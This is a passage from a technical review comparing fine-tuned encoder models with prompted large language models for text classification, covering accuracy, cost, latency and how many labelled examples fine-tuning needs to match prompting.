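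There is little evidence on the strongest LLMs. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on 239 relationships between court rulings, with 17 possible labels, three of which occur only once. It uses only prompting, on the grounds that fine-tuning is often impractical when data are scarce, so it offers no comparison with a trained encoder. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Luna with fine-tuned encoders on four emotions in ten datasets. The best systems without training, GPT-6 Luna among them, scored on average about one macro-F1 point lower than the encoders. But the researchers had first removed 5,237 texts that carried more than one of the four emotions, so their result applies only to single-label classification.

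### Encoders and LLMs together over thousands of labels

Many recent systems handle very long label lists by splitting the task into steps. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, used a search engine to find likely matches among 73,563 labelled medical concepts, then asked an LLM to pick a code from that short list. Of 33 LLMs, 28 scored an F1 above 80 without fine-tuning. The task was much easier than coding a discharge summary, because the LLM only had to choose the best match for each of 437 short clinical expressions.

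Libraries face a similar problem when they assign subjects to books and papers. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which 14 teams worked with 123,589 catalogue entries in English and German and the subject vocabulary that German libraries share. One competing system, Annif, was built mainly around conventional classifiers, including a tree-based method, a word-matching method and a transformer. It used LLMs for translations and extra training examples. A later version, described in *Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2025), also used an LLM to rank the candidate subjects.

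Another team had LLMs write keywords freely and used a search to match them to the nearest official subject terms, without training a classifier. According to *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), the competition's overview, this system had the top scores when subject specialists judged the results. Specialists can accept a sensible subject that the original cataloguer didn't choose, while an automatic F1 score counts it as a mistake, so the two kinds of evaluation may favour different systems.

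Ye, Zhang and colleagues went further and trained both kinds of model on the same labels. In *LLM-Enhanced Dual-Branch Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification* (2026), BERT and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters each have an output layer with a score for every label, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores. The measure is precision at *k*, the share of a model's *k* highest-ranked labels that are correct, which avoids the need for a threshold. On Wikipedia articles with 30,938 possible labels, the results were:

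| Model | Precision at 1 | Precision at 3 | Precision at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.74 | 77.99 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.02 | 79.81 | 70.94 |
| Both | 90.78 | 81.11 | 71.94 |

The fine-tuned Qwen scored higher than BERT, and combining the two raised the score by about another point. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models pick up different evidence because BERT reads in both directions and Qwen only from left to right. They may be right, but averaging two models often helps even when they are of the same kind. They didn't test a pair of BERTs or a pair of Qwens, and they trained with only one random seed.

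## Direct comparisons in which the encoder gets the full training set

A direct comparison avoids much of the uncertainty of pooled scores, because one research group runs both kinds of model on the same test texts. In the most common design, the encoder trains on thousands of labelled texts, and the LLM gets a prompt that describes the task, with at most a few examples. A company that already has labelled data, such as a shop with years of sorted mail, chooses between roughly these two options.

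### Four standard benchmarks

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four datasets are in English, and researchers have used them for years:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
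| SST-2 | Phrases from film reviews | 2 | 47,144 | 10,103 |
| AG News | News stories, by topic | 4 | 120,000 | 3,800 |
| DBPedia | Short descriptions, by type of thing | 14 | 560,000 | 7,000 |

Valdes Gonzalez trained each encoder three times from different random starting points and used separate validation texts to decide when to stop. One pass through the training data was enough every time. The LLMs had to answer with a single digit that stood for a label, which left no room for reasoning. Valdes Gonzalez tested each LLM with instructions alone and with one example per label added, which meant two examples for IMDB and 14 for DBPedia, and ran each prompt three times because commercial LLMs can answer the same request slightly differently.

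These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.43 | 94.42 | 94.43 | 99.40 |
| RoBERTa | 94.84 | 93.59 | 94.63 | 99.33 |
| DistilBERT | 92.73 | 93.49 | 94.11 | 99.40 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 96.11 | 87.00 | 87.93 | 96.12 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 96.16 | 90.45 | 89.65 | 97.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 96.45 | 91.78 | 91.35 | 98.83 |
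| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 96.48 | 94.41 | 90.56 | 98.39 |

Both LLMs beat every encoder on IMDB, where Claude classified about 205 more reviews correctly than RoBERTa, out of 12,500. On SST-2, BERT and few-shot Claude differ by about four correctly classified phrases. RoBERTa classified about 124 more AG News stories correctly than Claude, out of 3,800, and on DBPedia BERT made about 42 mistakes to Claude's 82. Valdes Gonzalez concludes that the encoders are at least as accurate as the LLMs on all the benchmarks, which is wrong for IMDB.

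Training labels can show a model how a dataset classifies ambiguous stories. One of the four examples in the AG News prompt, a story about Apple opening a second shop in Japan, is labeled science and technology, although business would be just as sensible. An encoder trained on 120,000 stories sees many such decisions, while adding the four examples to Claude's prompt lowered its score by 0.8 points.

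Sentiment depends less on convention, which probably helped the LLMs on IMDB as it did GPT-3.5 on Movie Reviews. BERT and its relatives can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they miss the end of a long review, which may also have given the LLMs an advantage. The LLMs may have benefited from seeing IMDB's reviews and ratings in training too, since the dataset is old and public.

The tie on SST-2 may overstate how well the encoders do. The training, validation and test texts total 67,349, the size of SST-2's official training set, which contains many overlapping phrases cut from the same sentences. If Valdes Gonzalez split that set at random, the encoders trained on phrases that overlap with those in the test set.

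### Cost and latency

Valdes Gonzalez also estimated what each model would cost per million texts, at prices from January 2026. The encoders ran on rented servers with two virtual processors and two gibibytes of memory. A million seconds on one server costs 2 × $24 for the processors and 2 × $2.50 for the memory, or $53. BERT's median time for an AG News story was 0.197 seconds, so a million stories would cost 0.197 × $53, or $10.44.

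LLM providers charge by the token. GPT-4o's zero-shot prompt for AG News averaged 106.4 tokens, at $2.50 per million, and its answer was one token, at $10 per million. A million stories therefore cost 106.4 × $2.50 + 1 × $10, or $276. Each cell below gives the cost per million texts and the median latency, which is the time between sending a request and getting the full answer:

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
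|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | $25, 480 ms | $8, 147 ms | $10, 197 ms | $11, 203 ms |
| RoBERTa | $33, 622 ms | $7, 133 ms | $10, 189 ms | $11, 206 ms |
| DistilBERT | $12, 235 ms | $5, 98 ms | $6, 108 ms | $7, 133 ms |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | $843, 345 ms | $192, 377 ms | $276, 411 ms | $463, 406 ms |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | $1,538, 395 ms | $387, 326 ms | $904, 332 ms | $1,903, 417 ms |
| Claude, zero-shot | $1,175, 1,313 ms | $327, 1,394 ms | $441, 1,435 ms | $752, 1,128 ms |
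| Claude, few-shot | $2,120, 1,315 ms | $600, 1,109 ms | $1,272, 1,003 ms | $2,702, 1,127 ms |

On every dataset, the cheapest LLM setup cost at least 24 times as much as the most expensive encoder. Adding examples roughly quadrupled the price on DBPedia because they make the prompt longer.

The difference in speed is much smaller. Valdes Gonzalez says the encoders were faster by one to two orders of magnitude, but on the three datasets with short texts they were between 1.7 and 14 times as fast. On IMDB, GPT-4o answered faster than BERT and RoBERTa. The encoders ran on two ordinary processors, which slowed them down on long reviews, and a graphics processor would probably reverse that result. On short texts, the encoders had fewer long delays. For AG News, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 5.7 seconds with few-shot Claude and less than 0.6 seconds with any encoder.

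Reasoning before answering makes an LLM even slower. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) ran eight open LLMs on the same GPU to classify why one scientific paper cites another. The reasoning models took between 22 and 653 times as long per request as the models that answered directly and were no more accurate.

The dollar figures leave out the cost of building the encoder. Training costs little, since one pass over AG News took BERT ten minutes on a GPU, but labels can be expensive. If people labeled the 120,000 training stories for five cents each (an invented price), the labels would cost $6,000. RoBERTa saves about $430 per million stories compared with zero-shot Claude, so it would have to classify about 14 million stories to recover that cost. A company that already has the labels would save money from the first story. A smaller training set would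 also cost less to label, often with little loss of accuracy.

To combine quality, cost and speed in one number, Valdes Gonzalez used this formula:

U = (F1 / cost) · exp(−latency / τ)

Here τ is the delay the user will tolerate, which Valdes Gonzalez set to 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. DistilBERT came first on every dataset at every τ. But the F1 scores differ by a few percent and the costs by a factor of up to several hundred, so cost mostly decides the ranking. A program that instantly marked every IMDB review as negative, at a dollar per million reviews, would rank above all seven setups. It's more useful to set the lowest acceptable accuracy and find the cheapest model that reaches it.

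### Patterns, rules and facts

Some tasks require knowledge that a training set can't supply. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed RGPT) chose six datasets they considered harder than the usual ones. Three contain Chinese hate speech: one in its original, often veiled wording, one with emoji in place of some words, and one with characters that sound like the originals. The other three are for deciding whether a passage in source code is legal text, whether code is malicious, and whether a statement such as "Beijing is a city in Palau" is true.

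Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders of about 100 to 125 million parameters. They prompted Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters for Chinese texts and Llama 3 with 8 billion for English ones, without examples. They also tried a method between the two, in which they took the vectors that the LLM computes for a text in one of its later layers and trained a small classifier on them. The LLM's own weights stayed the same. These are the F1 scores:

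| Dataset | Best encoder | Best classifier on the LLM's vectors | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, original | 89.4 | 82.1 | 65.9 |
| Hate speech, emoji | 84.9 | 78.5 | 61.5 |
| Hate speech, sound-alikes | 84.7 | 76.4 | 59.3 |
| Legal text | 96.0 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| True or false statements | 75.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 |

Zhang and colleagues divide the datasets into three types. In the hate speech, writers hide their meaning using patterns that encoders learn from examples. Legal text and malicious code follow fairly clear rules, and both the encoders and the classifiers that use the LLM's vectors did well on them. Judging whether a statement is true requires facts about the world, and both methods that used an LLM beat the encoders by more than ten points on this task.

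The last result is the most convincing, because no amount of training on other statements would teach an encoder where Beijing is. The division of the datasets into groups rests on little evidence. Three of the six datasets are versions of one collection, only one represents factual knowledge, and the researchers grouped them after they had the scores. The published version of the paper tests a broader range of tasks. The LLMs were also small. On hate speech, Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o scores from other researchers that are about ten points below the best encoder, while Qwen is more than 23 points below.

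The middle column of the table helps to explain the encoders' lead. On the original hate speech, training a small classifier on Qwen's vectors and the labels raised F1 by 16 points over prompting. Most of the gap between the prompted Qwen and the best encoder therefore came from the labels. The other seven points may come from full fine-tuning, the encoder's architecture or its Chinese pretraining.

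Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested stronger LLMs on telling human from machine translations, a task with subtle patterns. They trained two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 110,000 sentences of European Union legislation in English and Spanish, and prompted GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without examples. On English legislation, the LLMs recognised 68% to 74% of the human translations but only 16% to 23% of the machine translations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of these two recalls, was 42% to 49%, a little worse than guessing. XLM-R reached a balanced accuracy of 71% and mDeBERTa 66%.

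The encoders' lead depended on the test resembling the training data. On single sentences from medical documents, their balanced accuracy was 51% and 52%, about the same as the LLMs'. It rose to 74% and 86% when Yemanberhan and colleagues trained and tested the encoders on passages of up to 300 tokens, but the LLMs were not tested on these passages. The encoders also did worse on translation systems missing from their training data. On legislative sentences, XLM-R detected 88% of the output from the four systems it was trained on and 77% of the output from three others.

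Annotators' categories also matter a lot in classifying scientific citations. Bezerra and Amancio used one dataset with six reasons for citing a paper and another with three. The best fine-tuned encoders had macro-F1 scores of 70 and 85, and the best prompts got 62 and 76. When Bezerra and Amancio left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained only a classifier on their output, the encoders no longer reliably scored higher, so their advantage came from adapting the whole model to the task. The LLMs had between 8 and 20 billion parameters. The six-reason test had only 92 items, so the eight-point gap on it is uncertain.

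### Prompts that understated the LLMs

Similar comparisons go back to the first commercial chatbots, and some of the early ones are unreliable. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, compared five fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four political tasks. The fine-tuned models won all four, some by enormous margins:

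| Task | Best fine-tuned model, macro-F1 | Best of the three LLMs, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news | 90 | 84 |
| Tweets for or against a Supreme Court nominee | 93 | 57 |
| Anger in German political texts | 85 | 18 |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 82 | 26 |

The prompts and the scoring probably explain much of the last three gaps. For the tweets, Bucher and Martini asked about the stance "towards the given text" and never named the nominee, Brett Kavanaugh. In the anger task, which had two possible answers, the LLMs were right on only 15% to 20% of texts, while random guessing would get about half right. Scores that far below chance suggest that someone swapped the labels. Reversing Claude's answers would give it an accuracy of 85%, against 89% for the best fine-tuned model.

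The EU task had a different problem, a misleading category name in the prompt. The annotators' middle category, which held 83% of the texts, covered criticism of EU policies and demands for reform, but the prompt called it "Pro-Leave demands". A party can want to reform the EU without wanting to leave it, so an LLM that followed the prompt's wording would often choose the neutral label instead. Only the six-point gap on economic news is reasonable evidence, and even there the fine-tuned encoders were scored on 200 texts and the LLMs on the whole dataset, including the encoders' training texts.

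Newer LLMs can also fail because of a prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With examples in the prompt, the model answered yes to 304 of 308 clauses. On a set of 154 clauses, it got 53.9% right with the examples and 92.9% with the rule alone. A researcher who tried only the prompt with examples could have concluded that the model was unable to do the task.

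### Tests with LLMs released in 2026

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have narrowed the gap on some tasks. In *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) had two people separately label the sentiment of sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. They kept the sentences where both people agreed on the direction of the sentiment, trained encoders on 2,235 of them and tested every model on another 479. The LLMs got the annotators' instructions but no labelled examples.

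With three labels (negative, neutral and positive), Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro-F1 of 89.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash 89.1 and the best encoder, NepBERTa, 87.7. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's lead over NepBERTa runs from −1.5 to 5.1 points, so the test doesn't show which of the two is better. With five labels, adding "strongly negative" and "strongly positive", Claude scored 83.8 and the best encoder 73.4.

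Claude's macro-F1 lead on the five-point scale comes from rare labels. Its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.3% for NepBERTa. The training set had only 14 sentences that both annotators had called strongly negative, too few for the encoders to learn the category, and that label counts for a fifth of macro-F1. The LLMs' instructions included the label. The test set had just seven such sentences, so the size of Claude's lead is very uncertain.

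The encoder's score also depended on its tokenizer settings. By default, NepBERTa's tokenizer deletes many Nepali vowel signs. Baral and colleagues corrected this, which raised NepBERTa's three-label score from 79.3 to 87.7. With the default settings, Claude would have appeared to win by ten points. On the other hand, they had removed 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed about the direction, mostly over whether a sentence was neutral. Encoders trained on one annotator's labels could have learned that person's habits on such sentences, so removing the sentences may have helped the LLMs.

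A prompted LLM clearly outscored fine-tuned encoders on multi-label emotion classification of app reviews. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) used only 938 labelled sentences for eight emotions and a neutral label, and some of the labels were very rare. A single encoder for all the labels had a macro-F1 of 38.7, and a set of separate encoders for each label had 45.0. Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted with examples, reached 64.2. Its prompt also included the human annotators' guidelines, with definitions and rules for difficult cases, whereas the encoders had to learn the labelling convention from a few hundred sentences.

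Motger and colleagues then had an LLM write extra reviews for the rare emotions and changed the training loss to penalise missed labels more heavily. These changes raised the single encoder's score by about 20 points, to 59.1, and part of the gain came from the LLM-written reviews. The encoder could still classify a sentence up to a thousand times as fast as the LLMs.

The emotion tests with GPT-6 Luna favoured fine-tuning by a small margin, and other results from 2026 also favour it. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the best prompted LLM, Gemini Flash, classified 65.9% of 2,000 political events correctly, while the weakest of three fine-tuned models got 72.9%. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders beat every zero-shot setup at classifying replies to misinformation on Reddit. The evidence that the newest LLMs have caught up is strongest for sentiment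 classification.

### The objection that the comparison is unequal

Critics of these comparisons are right that the encoder's higher score is poor evidence that it is the more capable model, because it has trained on labels that a prompted LLM never gets. But a developer who has the labels is choosing between complete systems, and one of the encoder's advantages is that it can learn from thousands of examples with little compute. The unequal test is the relevant one for that developer, provided that future texts resemble the labelled ones.

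Bucher and Martini note that even a developer who prefers prompting needs some labelled texts to check the results. Prompting therefore rarely avoids the cost of labelling entirely, although a few hundred labels for checking cost far less than the 120,000 in AG News.

Before fine-tuning, the weights of an encoder's new output layer are random, so it can only guess. Withholding the labels from it would therefore not make the comparison fairer, but researchers can give them to both sides by fine-tuning the LLM too. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) did this in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, using 22 topic and sentiment datasets. They compared three traditional methods based on word counts, four small pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and five open LLMs with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained and tested every method on the same splits of the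 data, using five- or ten-fold cross-validation.

A fine-tuned LLM had the highest macro-F1 on 21 of the 22 datasets. Cunha and colleagues put the LLMs' average gain over the small models at 1.9%, but the scores they list show a larger one. The best LLM on each dataset is about 3.3 points ahead of the best small model on average, and more than five points ahead on six of the datasets. Here are some of the scores:

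| Dataset | SVM on word counts | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| SST-2 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| ohsumed | 72.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| TREC (types of question) | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

RoBERTa's score in the AG News row is almost the same as its score in the Valdes Gonzalez study. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 95.7 after training on the labels, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model in general, scored 91.35 from a prompt. The two studies used different test portions, so the comparison is rough, but four points is a large difference on this dataset. This suggests that the encoders beat the prompted LLMs on AG News mainly because they were trained on the labels, and that a model doesn't need to read in both directions to score high.

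The extra accuracy takes much more computing time. Training and testing on one portion of AG News took the SVM under three minutes, RoBERTa 2.4 hours and Llama 14 hours on the same machine. On average, the LLMs needed 8.5 times as long as the small models and 590 times as long as the traditional ones. The SVM beat RoBERTa by three points on 20 Newsgroups, perhaps because Cunha and colleagues cut each text to at most 256 tokens for RoBERTa, while the SVM could use every word.

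## Experiments that vary the number of labelled examples

The encoders in most direct comparisons were trained on thousands of labelled texts, but someone starting a new classifier may have only fifty. A fine-tuned encoder needs labelled texts and is often very good with ten thousand, while a zero-shot LLM scores the same however many there are. The break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which the fine-tuned encoder matches the prompted LLM. Researchers find it by training the encoder on larger and larger samples and plotting its scores as a learning curve.

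### Where two learning curves cross

Statisticians were comparing learning curves long before LLMs existed. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label *y* given a text *x*. A generative classifier learns p(x, y), the joint probability of the text and the label. It usually does this in two parts, how common each label is and how probable each text is under that label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

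p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

For the shop's mail, a generative classifier would learn what refund and delivery messages each look like, then pick the label under which a new message is more probable. A discriminative classifier would learn only what separates the two kinds of message.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares a generative classifier, naive Bayes, with a discriminative one, logistic regression. Both use a weighted sum of the features and differ only in how they find the weights. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs under each label and treats the words as independent. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until they predict the labels well.

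Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more mistakes than naive Bayes, because it finds the best possible weights, while naive Bayes can end up with worse ones if the words aren't independent. But naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with far fewer examples. With *n* features, it needs a number proportional to log *n*, provided that enough of the features carry information about the label, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to *n*.

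The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately. After *m* examples of a label, the chance that any given estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). With *n* words and two labels there are 2n estimates, so the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). Keeping that chance below 5% for an ε of 0.1 takes about 565 examples per label with 1,000 words and about 680, or a fifth more, with 10,000 words.

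Suppose that naive Bayes has a final error of 20% and logistic regression one of 12%, and that after *m* examples they are still 60/√m and 180/√m points above those limits. The figures are invented, but the theory gives roughly this shape:

| Labelled examples | Naive Bayes, error (%) | Logistic regression, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| 100 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| 225 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
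| 400 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| 1,600 | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 20.6 | 13.8 |

The generative model is better until the number of examples passes 225, when the discriminative model overtakes it. Ng and Jordan's experiments on 15 datasets supported the theory, but Xue and Titterington disputed it with their own experiments and simulations in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* (2008). *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the proof to tasks with more than two labels.

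### Whether the theory applies to prompting

Scherp and colleagues interpret fine-tuning as the discriminative side of this comparison and in-context learning as the generative side. The resemblance is clear, since a prompted LLM tends to score higher when labels are scarce and a fine-tuned encoder when they are plentiful.

The curves cross for different reasons, though. Ng and Jordan's two classifiers trained on the same labelled examples, whereas a zero-shot LLM gets none, so its score on a graph is a horizontal line. The line's height depends on what the model learned in pretraining and on how closely the label names match the annotators' convention. The theory also doesn't imply that the line should stay below the encoder's final score. Naive Bayes has a higher final error because it wrongly treats words as independent, an assumption that an LLM doesn't make.

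A prompted LLM isn't a generative classifier in the strict sense. A generative classifier puts each label in front of the text in turn and chooses the one that makes the text most probable. A prompt normally puts the text first and the label last, so the model estimates the probability of the label given the text, as an encoder does. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) puts the formulation now common with pretrained language models in a separate category, "pseudo-generative". BERT isn't purely discriminative either, because it learned to predict hidden words before it trained on labels.

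Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested the theory on transformers. They trained every model from scratch on between 128 and 4,096 labelled examples, and on the full training sets, for nine datasets. With three model sizes and three random seeds, this took 2,835 runs. They compared five kinds of classifier:

- an encoder with an output layer, which is discriminative
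- a left-to-right model that reads the label first and then scores the text, which is strictly generative
- a left-to-right model that reads the text first and then predicts the label
- a masked model that learns to fill in blanks, including a blank for the label
- a diffusion model, which learns to restore texts whose tokens have been replaced by blanks

The crossing was clearest in models with six layers. The diffusion model scored highest on every dataset when there were few examples, and the encoder passed it as the number grew. With 12 layers, the diffusion model and the strictly generative left-to-right model beat the encoder on small samples. On large samples, the masked model scored highest on all nine datasets, which the theory doesn't predict. With one layer there was no crossing. Every model was close to chance on small samples, and only the encoder kept improving as examples were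 added.

The left-to-right model that reads the text first is the closest of the five to a prompted LLM. It generally did worse than the strictly generative version on small samples, and its scores varied more. If in-context learning worked well because it is generative, this model should have done well on small samples.

Kasa and colleagues also measured calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. The shop would need a well-calibrated classifier if it wanted to pass doubtful messages to a person. On film reviews with five possible ratings, the 12-layer encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, while the masked model was well calibrated only with a lot of data. On small samples, the strictly generative left-to-right model was better calibrated than the text-first version on seven of the nine datasets.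 Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

Training from scratch isolates the effect of the training method, as intended, but it also removes the pretraining that lets BERT and GPT work with few labels. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of the number of labels at which the two would score equally.

### An estimate of about 100 labels

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) made the first careful estimate of how many labelled examples fine-tuning needs to match prompting, which was about 100 on average. They used eight English datasets. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on samples ranging from ten texts to the whole training set, and repeated each run 100 times with different random seeds, which changed both the labelled texts and the starting weights. They prompted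 six other models with and without demonstrations, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion.

The table gives the break-even point between the best fine-tuned encoder and the best prompted model on each dataset. The number in brackets is a more cautious break-even point, at which the encoder's average score minus one standard deviation is above the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation.

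| Dataset | Task | Labels needed to beat a zero-shot prompt | Labels needed to beat a prompt with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film review | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 350 (500) | 375 (700) |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 350 (700) | 500 (never) |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no question about a passage | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |
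| AG News | Four news topics | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| TREC | Six types of question | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| SNIPS | Seven requests to an assistant | 30 (40) | 50 (never) |
| DBPedia | Fourteen types of thing | 40 (40) | 50 (100) |

Against the best zero-shot model on each dataset, the eight break-even points have a median of 195 labelled examples and a mean of 680, which is high because BoolQ needs 4,250. The headline figure of 100 is lower, probably because it averages over all the models, including weak ones.

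The number in brackets is more useful to a developer, who labels only one set of examples and may be unlucky with it, whereas Pecher and colleagues averaged over 100 random samples. Allowing for bad luck usually doubled or tripled the number of labels needed. On SNIPS, the encoder matched the best prompt after 50 labels on average, but never clearly beat it, even with all 15,000.

Encoders needed many more labels on the four two-class tasks than on the four with more classes. The number of classes may not be the cause, because the kind of task also differed. The two-class tasks came from general benchmarks of language understanding, and the others were about topics, intents and question types. BoolQ, one of the two-class tasks, is mainly a reading test, and a small encoder has to learn from the labelled examples how to answer questions.

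*Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (Wang, Qu and Ye, 2024) found a similar pattern on political texts. It compared the larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 200, 500 and 1,000 examples, with GPT-4o, prompted with up to two examples per class. On economic news with two labels, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.9% with more training examples, and GPT-4o matched it with two examples per class. On party manifestos with eight topics, RoBERTa reached 53.9% with only 200 examples, and no prompt got above 48.8%.

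All of these LLMs date from 2024 or earlier. Pecher and colleagues also used the same prompt, developed on Mistral, for every model, so some of the others might have scored higher with their own prompts. A higher LLM score would raise the horizontal line, and the fine-tuned encoder would need more labelled examples to break even.

### Estimates from late 2026

The newest estimate uses a typed decision model, a type of model that appeared in September 2026. Such a model reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing an answer (Rafe and Das, 2026, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*). The first, a commercial model from TypeSafe called Jev, needs no labelled examples, so a developer can use it like a zero-shot LLM.

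Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, trained the large version of DeBERTa on 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and more labelled texts and compared it with Jev on the same test items. They counted the encoder as ahead once the 95% confidence interval for its lead was entirely above zero. The scores are macro-F1:

| Dataset | Labels in the dataset | Jev, zero-shot | DeBERTa, all training data | Examples DeBERTa needs to overtake Jev |
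|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100 to 250 |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250 to 500 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to an assistant) | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | more than 14,939 |

On TREC, Pecher and colleagues needed 30 labels to match the best zero-shot prompt, or 50 with the cautious method, while Iqbal and colleagues needed more than 1,000 to overtake Jev. The studies used different encoders, training splits and criteria, but Iqbal and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a stronger encoder than BERT or RoBERTa-base, so most of the increase probably comes from a better zero-shot model. Jev may also have trained on TREC, which is an old public dataset.

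Here the break-even point rises with the number of labels, the opposite of what Pecher and colleagues found. Both results probably occur because the break-even point depends on how well the large model does without examples and how quickly the encoder learns. Jev scores only 51.4 on hate speech, where annotators' conventions matter a lot, so an encoder catches up within 250 examples. On CLINC150, Jev makes few mistakes, and 2,500 examples are only about 17 per label for the encoder. With 100 examples, a third of the labels have none, and DeBERTa is 76 points behind Jev.

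Iqbal and colleagues also trained an LLM, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, on the same samples. With 100 examples, it was 2.6 points behind Jev on CLINC150 and 7 points ahead on hate speech. Qwen can use the names and descriptions of the labels from the start, while DeBERTa's output layer starts from random weights and has to learn each label from its examples. This is partly why DeBERTa needs so many labelled examples on the two assistant datasets.

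Two features of the experiment make the break-even points uncertain. On the two assistant datasets, each system chose from about 20 options that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing from all 64 or 150. Iqbal and colleagues also chose DeBERTa's training settings using a separate set of 498 to 2,994 labelled texts, which are not counted in the table. When they repeated the experiment and drew the tuning texts from the stated budget, the ranges for DeBERTa stayed the same, although its scores with 100 examples fell.

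These experiments didn't include the strongest generative LLMs. Rafe and Das cite an evaluation on 18 social-science tasks in which the best LLM for each task usually beat Jev. On such tasks, an encoder would probably need more labels to match the best LLM than to match Jev.

Few labels can be enough when the texts are repetitive. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, labelled 231 emails from one inbox and trained a logistic regression on word counts, using about 185 emails at a time. The classifier sorted emails into six types with 78.8% accuracy, against 74.0% for the best zero-shot model, Gemma 4. It was also the most accurate on urgency and on whether an email needed a reply, though its lead over the best hosted model was never statistically significant. One person made the labels, starting from AI models' suggestions, and those suggestions may have helped the LLMs.

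Accuracy made the small classifier look better than it was. It never predicted the two rarest types, offers and spam, which had five and three emails. When Lucca used the predictions to decide what an email assistant should do, the classifier caused the assistant to ignore 18% of the emails that needed a reply or a task, compared with 4% for the best generative model. Making the classifier more cautious reduced its share to 10%.

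### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

A developer with a few hundred labelled texts could also put them all in the prompt. Pecher and colleagues gave their LLMs as many demonstrations as the context allowed, or fewer if adding more lowered the scores. This raised the break-even point from 40 labels to 300 on AG News and from 350 to 9,000 on SST-2, but only from 350 to 375 on MRPC.

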